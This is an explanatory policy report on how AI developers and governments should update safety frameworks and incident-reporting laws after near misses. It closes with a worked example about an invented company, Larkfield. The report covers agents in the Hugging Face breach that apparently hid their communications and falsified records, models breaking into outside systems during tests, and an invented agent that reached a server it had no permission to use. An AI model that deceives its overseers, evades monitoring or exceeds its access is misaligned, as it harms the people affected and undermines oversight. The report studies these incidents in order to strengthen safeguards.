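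The weakness is that the government decides when its own work is complete. In its entry for recommendation 57, the UK government says that a future law will make a measure compulsory, then immediately calls the work "complete" and "fully discharged". The government may have done everything the Inquiry asked, but if the recommendation depended on the law, the NTSB would probably want to see it before treating the work as complete.

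The Inquiry also recommended a public record of the government's responses to inquiries, coroners and select committees, with reasons for any refusal and an annual report to Parliament. This is now a legal requirement, according to the Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026). A parliamentary committee is still considering how Parliament should check the government's claims, and should finish in early 2027.

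A government can complete recommendations while buildings remain unsafe. At the end of July 2026, the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, and owners had finished repairs on 1,833 of them, or 39 per cent. The government estimates that it has found only 64 to 81 per cent of the buildings its repair programmes will eventually include, which implies that owners have repaired 25 to 32 per cent of the total nine years after the fire. An AI developer should count the systems to which it has applied a new rule, as well as the clauses it has rewritten.

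### A closure record for a safety framework

Anthropic already publicly grades its progress on a list of safety goals. In April 2026, it announced that it had achieved two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that security has improved. Anthropic recognised that the work was unfinished and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. A closure record should likewise include evidence that the change works.

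The example below uses the recommendation suggested earlier for connecting separate warnings. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and response | Link each report of unauthorised agent activity to other open alerts within 24 hours. Accepted in full on 1 October |
| Owner | Manager of the incident log, with a named deputy |
| Systems covered | 46 of 50 test environments. The other four must comply by 15 November |
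| Evidence | Original logs for the last 40 reports, including three that staff linked late |
| Test date and result | 20 October. Two teams each received half of a fictional warning, and one person had both halves after 19 hours |
| Independent sign-off | Refused until the last four environments comply and staff explain the late reports |
| Status | Open, acceptable response |
| Next check | Six months after closure, and before each much more capable model enters use |

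One successful test is weak evidence. A procedure that works only 70 per cent of the time will usually pass a single test, but it will pass five in a row only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). The developer should therefore run several unannounced tests. If a check fails after a recommendation has been closed, the recommendation should reopen automatically under its original number, so that readers can see that the first remedy did not last.

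The person who signs off should not report to the owner or have helped to design the remedy. An outside member of the committee that votes on revisions could do this, with technical help. Few companies have anyone in that role now. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks zero for internal audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that someone completed the record above, but would not have to check whether the two halves of a real warning would reach the same person.

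## Revising government rules and guidance

A developer can change its own framework, but only a government can make competitors follow the same rule, and governments are usually slower. In the United States, for example, a fire can lead to a change in the model code for fire safety, but the change doesn't apply in states that have not adopted the new edition.

### How a model code becomes law

A state usually adopts a model code by naming one edition in a statute or regulation and adding its own amendments. When the International Code Council publishes a new edition, the old one stays in force until the legislature or a state building council acts. Officials must first review hundreds of changes, hold hearings and train inspectors, often while builders object to the cost. The council publishes a new edition every three years, so a state that takes two years to adopt each one is up to date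 only a third of the time.

Skipping an edition makes the delay much longer. Suppose a fire in 2024 leads to a change in the 2027 edition. A state that skips that edition and takes two years to adopt the 2030 edition would not enforce the change until 2032, eight years after the fire.

A state could shorten the delay by adopting each new edition automatically. But legislators would then be letting a private body write future law, which courts in some states may treat as an unlawful delegation. Any mistakes in a new edition would also become law, as would the result of a packed meeting like the NFPA's in 1980. A separate vote on each edition lets the state catch such problems, but it gives a rule's opponents another chance to defeat it, as home builders did with sprinklers.

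Local amendments can make a building code stricter or weaker. Los Angeles suspended the suspect steel connection in 1994 before the model code changed, but another city might drop a requirement. Builders who work in several towns also have to learn each one's rules. A state can limit these problems by setting a minimum that cities may only strengthen.

### Relaxing codes to reduce housing costs

Some states have restricted updates to their building codes. North Carolina has frozen changes until 2031, according to *Building and Fire Safety Codes Save Lives. Why Are States Weakening Them?*, an opinion article in Governing by Jim Pauley, president of the National Fire Protection Association. He adds that lawmakers in several states are considering bills to allow new six-storey residential buildings with a single stairway.

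Pauley argues that these laws bypass expert review and that their only real benefit is higher profits for the building industry. He cites a New Year's fire at a bar in the Swiss Alps that killed 41 people. Reports suggest that sparklers lit soundproofing foam, the same kind of material that burned at The Station in 2003. The fire shows that the hazard remains, but it is weak evidence against freezing a code. Officials had not carried out the bar's annual inspections for five years, and a newer code would have made little difference without enforcement.

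Supporters of the single-stair bills argue, like critics of England's second-staircase rule, that a second stairway takes up too much of a small site. New York City and Seattle have long allowed some single-stair buildings of up to six storeys. Builders also say that frequent code changes raise their costs. Pauley's claim that only builders benefit is too strong, because buyers and tenants may get part of the saving. The NFPA also has a financial interest, because it sells its codes.

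A single-stair law is easier to defend than a freeze. Legislators can limit it to small buildings with sprinklers and later compare fires in those buildings with fires elsewhere. A freeze blocks changes that nobody has proposed yet, including any that would make construction cheaper. If a fire in 2027 exposed a fault in North Carolina's code, the fault could remain for four years unless lawmakers made an exception. A government that wants to give AI developers stable rules could limit routine changes to one date a year and keep a separate procedure for urgent ones.

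### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
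- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

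Only the fourth kind can include a near miss. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original definition of a safety incident, published by the New York State Senate, required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" but not harm itself, so it could have covered many near misses. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that brought the Act into line with California's, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York now has the same four kinds of incident but a shorter reporting deadline of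 72 hours. That period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a final finding.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

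Near misses matter more when a signatory reassesses its framework, which it must do at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. A near miss can be such a reason only if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable, which is the same high bar as in METR's template.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
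| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Must developers report near misses? | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Generally not, though some security breaches may count |
| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, and after some incidents and near misses |
| Who can change the definition of an incident? | The legislature | The legislature, though a state agency can write rules to implement the law | EU legislators, though the AI Office can organise a revision of the code |

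California also requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches updates, "including any criteria that trigger updates". This is the closest the law comes to requiring review triggers, but the word "any" appears to let a developer have none. A small amendment requiring developers to name at least one trigger based on incidents and one based on near misses would have a large effect. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to say which event prompted the change.

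### How California narrowed its definition

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered more events than the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The table compares the two, using the description of the July version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Event | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
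| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

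The last change made the law stricter, but the others removed most near misses from its scope. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its September analysis that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

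The change on model weights is the hardest to defend. A thief who copies a model is unlikely to injure anyone while doing so, and any harm may come months later, after others have passed on the copies. Under the earlier wording, the state would have learned of the theft while there was still time to warn likely victims. Removing property damage from the loss-of-control clause is also odd for a law about AI, because a model that escapes a test is more likely to damage computer systems than to injure someone directly.

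### Testing the law against the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody reported a death or injury and the damage did not approach $1 billion.

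The fourth is less clear. OpenAI's agents communicated through a hidden channel, and some falsified parts of their records. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking ability, not whether models would deceive the company. The duty to report could then have depended on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not define. The official spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their finding about the falsified records, so the state may have reached its view without that evidence.

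Under the July 2025 version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, because deception alone was enough to require a report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered it. Both claims are made in hindsight, though the July text supports at least the first.

A wider definition would have helped only if it had covered the early warnings. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, a day after staff found the stolen credentials, so neither state's deadline would have produced an earlier report. But if the deadlines had run from the security alert of 27 June, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, eight days before the agents regained internet access. California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Reporting to a state agency would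 have required someone to write down what staff knew, which might have brought the separate warnings together, although the report would not have stopped the agents by itself.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, since a stolen laptop or a phishing email is little evidence of how dangerous an AI model is. The definition could exclude such incidents by covering only events in which a model itself bypasses a safeguard or enters a system without permission.

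Newsom's office said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its updating procedure does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part that failed. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change the department recommends needs a vote of the legislature.

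The gap could also distort the evidence lawmakers rely on. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If events like the Hugging Face breach do not count as critical safety incidents, the first summary could show few incidents or none for a year in which several developers' models broke into outside systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy and that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

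### Proposals since July 2026

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Under OpenAI's definition, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers should look for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise the third party.

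The definition's use of "could" is an improvement because it covers near misses. But the definition requires a threat to outsiders, so it might exclude models that deceive staff or compromise the developer's own systems, as in OpenAI's outage in early July. OpenAI had also already adopted much of this monitoring, so the requirement might be a greater burden on its competitors. That does not make the proposal wrong, but legislators should ask who would have to change their practices.

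**California's December bills.** On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make the largest changes to SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control events. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which SB 53 leaves largely to their own frameworks.

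AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. It would also define a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research, instead of by revenue, which would include a company that builds very capable models but sells little.

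The one-hour deadline is the most debatable part. The people who understand an incident in its first hour are usually busy trying to stop it, and an early report may be wrong. Business groups similarly objected to SB 53's 15-day deadline because developers may not know all the facts by then. SB 53 already lets developers correct a report later, so a sensible one-hour rule would require only a warning and a contact, with the details to follow.

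Lawmakers announced a wider package the same day, including emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is backing a bill to slow AI development.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. That month, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted national rules and compatible international standards. The day before that report, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its models hacking outside systems during tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

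Dario Amodei's November plan, discussed earlier, would go beyond reporting by letting the government block risky training. It would require a waiting period before developers use a "much stronger" model to help build the next one, so someone would have to define "much stronger" and keep the definition current. Critics who called the plan regulatory capture would have a better case if the leading developers controlled those revisions.

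A federal law could also stop states from updating their own rules. DWT reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that his proposed national framework would override some of them. OpenAI supports "reverse federalism", Lehane's term in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for states agreeing on common rules that a national standard can then adopt. The company says that "harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place", according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*. But a federal law that replaced state rules without a way to update its own could have the same effect nationwide as North Carolina's freeze.

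**Britain and the European Union.** On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain plans to pursue the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

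An agreement among G20 members could stop developers from avoiding a rule by moving tests abroad. But countries that disagree about AI may settle on vague principles, and waiting for them would delay a reporting duty that Britain could adopt alone. It could pass a short law on incident reports now and amend it if the Compact sets a stricter standard.

In the European Union, the main change is in enforcement. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. This power strengthens enforcement of the existing definition of a serious incident but does not widen it to cover more near misses.

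None of these proposals had become law by 7 December 2026. AB 1 had only just entered the legislature, and OpenAI's amendments, Amodei's plan and the Compact were still requests or outlines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would require regulators to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues against wider rules on the grounds that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation and bases rules on demonstrated risks, not hypothetical ones. This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards, but a weaker one against requiring reports of near misses, because a safeguard's failure demonstrates a risk even if nobody was hurt.

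### Choosing how a rule will be updated

Even a government that writes a good definition in 2027 will need to change it. The simplest method is to set fixed review dates, so that reviews take place even in years without a public incident and companies can prepare for them. But a regulator can avoid an argument by putting off an urgent question until the next review, and annual reviews alone are too slow given how quickly AI models advance. Legislators can also ignore the findings, as they could with the recommendations of California's Department of Technology. Requiring a written answer within 60 days would make the findings harder to ignore.

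Urgent guidance and emergency orders are faster. The Office of Emergency Services could use its proposed powers under AB 1 to stop a test on the day a model escaped. But a governor could use the same powers to punish a company that had criticised the government, or a well-connected company could have a rival's work suspended. Each order should therefore state the evidence for it, expire soon and be open to a quick appeal in court. Guidance that is not legally binding also needs an end date, because others may treat it as binding, as mortgage lenders did after the Grenfell Tower fire.

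A law can also refer to an outside standard, so that the law's requirements change when experts revise the standard. California already allows a limited version of this for incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and the office must withdraw permission if the rule no longer meets that condition. This protects the state if the federal government later weakens its rule, whereas a law that automatically adopts each new version of a building code lacks that protection.

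The main risk is that the regulated companies will control the standard. Few people outside these companies have the necessary knowledge, and the experts move between employers. Of the contributors to the report on SB 53 described above, one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate and spread useful knowledge, but they make it harder to find a standards committee with no ties to the industry. A government can reduce the risk by adopting one dated version of the standard at a time and publishing its own reasons for accepting each change.

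Expiry clauses force legislators to review a rule, which is useful when they had little evidence the first time. They also help opponents, who need only block a renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal. If a reporting law has an 85 per cent chance of surviving each renewal, it has only about a 52 per cent chance of surviving four (0.85⁴). Expiry clauses therefore suit emergency orders and detailed technical requirements better than the basic duty to report, because the government needs those reports to judge its other rules.

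For SB 53, a combination would work better than any one of these. The legislature could keep the reporting duty permanent and add the definition of a critical safety incident to the Department of Technology's yearly review. It could also let the Office of Emergency Services add a new kind of reportable event in an emergency, but the addition would lapse after 180 days unless legislators confirmed it. The office could not remove any kind of event, so a company could not lobby it to drop an inconvenient one.

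California could collect reports of less serious near misses through a channel it already has. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could require them to include a count of bypassed safeguards, with a sentence on each cause. Three months is too long to wait when a model has reached an outside system, so those cases should have New York's 72-hour deadline. But with a quarterly count, the state could see whether escapes were becoming more common before one caused the harm that the present definition requires.

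## A worked example: from near miss to revised clause in ninety days

The AI developer in this example, Larkfield, its near miss and all its figures are invented. The laws and the practices of other companies are real. Suppose Larkfield is large enough for the California and New York laws to apply, has signed the European Union's code of practice, and has adopted the review triggers, nine-member committee and closure record proposed earlier.

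On 2 February 2027, Larkfield is testing how well an AI agent writes software. The agent has permission to use only the computers in its test environment, but it reaches the login page of a company server that holds backup copies of customers' data. No alert sounds, but an engineer looking into a slow network happens to see the connection and stops the run before the agent logs in. If the agent had opened a file, this would have been an incident rather than a near miss.

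| Day | Date in 2027 | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 February | The event meets a trigger and a review opens | Head of safeguards |
| 2 | 4 February | An interim rule starts | Head of safeguards |
| 7 | 9 February | Staff secure the records and admit outside investigators | Manager of the incident log |
| 35 | 9 March | Findings arrive | Outside investigators |
| 50 | 24 March | Staff finish costing the options | Head of risk assessment |
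| 65 | 8 April | The committee votes | Committee of nine |
| 70 | 13 April | Larkfield publishes the new clause with reasons | Secretary to the board's safety committee |
| 90 | 3 May | Existing systems comply, and the fix has passed its tests | Head of safeguards, with independent sign-off |

### The first week

A maintenance change had left the connection open, and a technician closes it within an hour. The engineer's manager then makes the first mistake by filing the event as an "infrastructure fault". The mistake is visible on the form, where the manager has named the faulty component but left the line for triggers considered blank. The manager of the incident log returns the form that afternoon. Larkfield's framework promises isolated test environments, so a safeguard named in the framework has failed, and the head of safeguards becomes the owner of the review.

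Two days later, the head of safeguards bans agents under test from connecting to anything outside their environment and allows exceptions only in writing. The first draft applies the ban "until further notice", with no expiry date. This mistake comes to light when a team requests an exception, because the form requires an end date no later than the ban's. The head of safeguards adds an expiry date of 5 May, 90 days after the start, and specifies what evidence is needed to lift the ban sooner. Without that request, the mistake might have shown up on day 50, in a costing that treated the ban as normal practice.

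Larkfield needs both the date and the evidence. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept many research workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Such a condition for resuming work does not by itself oblige anyone to decide by a particular day.

On day 7, staff suspend the routine deletion of logs. The EU code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information about the lead-up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before a company knows to keep it. Larkfield normally deletes evaluation logs after 11 weeks, so it still has those from the 10 weeks before the near miss. If staff had suspended deletion on day 0, they would have saved another week's logs.

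Two outside investigators arrive the same day. They may choose which runs to examine and may rerun the model in a sealed copy of the environment. Under their contract, Larkfield generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. The EU code sets this limit for outside evaluators of models already on the market, so Larkfield has to write it into the contract for an internal test.

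### Findings and costs

The investigators search the logs of 5,000 runs from those ten weeks. In ten of them, an agent had reached a company system outside its area, though none had logged in. The engineer had seen only one of these cases, by chance. Larkfield monitored connections to the internet but not to its own servers.

Seven of the ten runs used the connection left open after maintenance. The other three each used a different route, so by the Good-Turing estimate there is about a 30 per cent chance that the next such run will use a route not yet seen. In each run, only one safeguard stood between the agent and the system it reached.

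At one case a week, Larkfield could expect about 52 a year. Staff draft three clauses and replay the ten runs under each.

| Draft | Wording | Yearly cost | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "Staff must close temporary connections to test environments after maintenance." | $50,000 | About 16 |
| Adopted | Two separate barriers and an automatic stop (full text below) | $4 million | About 5, each stopped within a minute |
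| Too costly | "Staff may test agents only on computers with no connection to any other network." | $30 million | None |

Monitoring accounts for about $2 million, half the cost of the adopted draft. Larkfield spends $10 million a year on computing power for these tests and assumes that monitoring will add roughly 20 per cent, the overhead Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring. The other $2 million pays for the second barrier and regular testing.

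Suppose one case in 50 would lead to a data breach costing $50 million, so each case costs $1 million on average. The adopted draft prevents about ten more cases a year than the narrow one, at roughly $380,000 each, so it is worth the extra expense. The most expensive draft would prevent the last five at about $5 million each, and would break even only if one case in ten led to a breach. Staff also estimate that this draft would cut the number of tests by a third, so Larkfield might miss a dangerous ability in a new model.

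These calculations are based on ten cases and a guess about how often such a case would become a breach. They also leave out catastrophic harm, which is reasonable for this coding test but would not be for a model close to one of the framework's highest thresholds.

### The vote and the new text

The committee has 15 days to read the investigators' report, the cost estimates and the company's objections. One of the company's members on the committee helped to build the test environments, so a substitute votes instead. On 8 April the committee adopts the clause by six votes to three. A permanent clause needs seven votes, so this one lapses after a year unless the committee renews it. The time limit partly meets the objection of the three opponents, who wanted more data than ten cases could provide. The next day the board confirms that it will not refuse the change.

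The old clause was a single sentence:

> Larkfield evaluates agents in isolated environments with appropriate monitoring.

The EU code requires a company that reassesses its framework to check whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. Nobody at Larkfield could answer the second question, because "appropriate" had no agreed meaning. The new clause can be checked line by line:

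> (a) At least two separately managed barriers must stop an agent under test from reaching any system it has no permission to use, including Larkfield's own systems.
>
> (b) Monitoring must detect any attempt to reach such a system and stop the run within one minute, without waiting for a person.
>
> (c) For each environment design and each new model, staff must switch off each barrier, and then the automatic stop, one at a time in a sealed copy of the environment. The agent must not reach any other system in 300 runs with each one off.
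>
> (d) Outside testers must follow this clause.
>
> (e) New environments must comply from 13 April 2027 and existing ones by 3 May 2027. The interim rule of 4 February covers existing environments until they comply.
>
> (f) This clause lapses on 13 April 2028 unless the committee renews it.

Without the transition date in paragraph (e), Larkfield would break its own framework as soon as it published the clause, because most of its environments would not yet comply. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Setting a transition date is a better way to avoid a violation than replacing "must" with "may".

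Larkfield publishes the clause on 13 April with a marked-up comparison, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions. The entry in the change log reads:

> Version 2.4, dated 13 April 2027, makes this framework stricter. On 2 February an agent under test reached a company server. A search found nine similar cases. One safeguard had failed in each, and no monitor raised an alert. We have withheld the routes the agents used.

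According to AGORA's copy of the California law, a developer may redact a published document to protect its cybersecurity, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. METR's template also includes an independent expert's comment on whether each redaction is appropriate. Larkfield includes one too, because it would otherwise be the only judge of what it hides.

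The clause takes effect immediately because the 30 days' notice suggested earlier for non-urgent changes would have delayed it until day 100, eight days after the interim rule expired. Larkfield still invites comments and will answer them at the first review.

### Testing the fix and closing the record

Larkfield has 38 test environments, all built to the same design, and two of them belong to outside testers. It also has to remove old access permissions from its internal models, and it allows seven days to do this. The official list has ten models, but a search finds an eleventh, a research model that nobody has used since the autumn.

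On 21 April, the head of safeguards reports 300 clean reruns and asks to close the recommendation. The outside committee member who must approve the closure notices that every rerun began with the same task and the same open connection. Staff have tested the fix only against the original failure, and paragraph (c) requires much more.

Staff start again with varied tasks and switch off one safeguard at a time. With the first safeguard off, the agent reaches a dummy server in four of 300 runs. The second safeguard turns out to rely on the same out-of-date list of permissions as the first, so the two were not separately managed. Staff give the second safeguard its own list and repeat the test with 300 runs for each of the three safeguards, and all 900 runs are clean.

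| Part of the record | Entry on 3 May 2027 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and response | Keep agents under test away from systems outside their area even if one safeguard fails. Accepted in full on 8 April |
| Owner | Head of safeguards, with a named deputy |
| Systems covered | 38 of 38 test environments and 11 of 11 internal models |
| Evidence | Settings for every environment, the original logs and the results of all three tests |
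| Test of 21 April | 300 clean reruns. Rejected because all of them repeated the original failure |
| Test of 26 April | Four failures in 300 runs with the first barrier off |
| Test of 30 April | No failures in 900 runs, with each of three safeguards off in turn |
| Independent sign-off | Given on 3 May by an outside committee member who had no part in designing the fix |
| Status | Closed, acceptable action |
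| Interim rule | Lifted on 3 May by the same committee member, two days before it would have expired |
| Next check | 3 November 2027, and before each much more capable model enters use |
| Reopens if | An agent reaches a system outside its area, or monitoring misses an attempt |

The record keeps both the failed test and the rejected test. If a later model gets past the second barrier, investigators will know that the barrier has been faulty before.

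### Where the deadlines come from

Most of the timetable is a matter of judgement. The table below lists the legal deadlines that come closest to applying, which Larkfield either meets easily or never triggers.

| Deadline | Source | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (New York) or 15 days (California) | State laws | No report due |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Both state laws | Due by 9 May, published on 13 April |
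| Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of final approval | EU code, for companies that sign it | Due by 16 April, sent on 13 April |

Larkfield owes neither state a report because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived the company. Its lawyers record that conclusion in the first week and recheck it when the findings arrive. If the investigators had shown on 9 March that the agent had deceived its monitors in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, Larkfield would have had to report to New York by 12 March and to California by 24 March.

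The EU code requires an update to the framework itself "without undue delay" after an assessment, but gives no number of days. Larkfield takes 30 days from the findings to the vote. Another company could reasonably take 20 or 45, depending on how much cost estimating it has to do and how often its committee can meet.

The 28 days for the investigation match the time METR and Redwood Research took at OpenAI from agreement to publication. That inquiry had a narrower remit but examined a much larger event, so the match is only a rough guide. Published practice is less helpful for timing the vote. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it would take its completed review to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, but it gave no date.

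If the investigators need more time, Larkfield should move the vote and extend the interim rule once, to 3 August. It has less freedom to delay the first week's steps, because logs disappear and agents keep running while it waits.

If the agent had logged in and copied customers' data, Larkfield would probably also have had to send the AI Office a first report within five days, by 7 February. It would then have had to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first update would have been due by 7 March, two days before the investigators' findings, but the code lets a company state in its report which facts it does not yet have.
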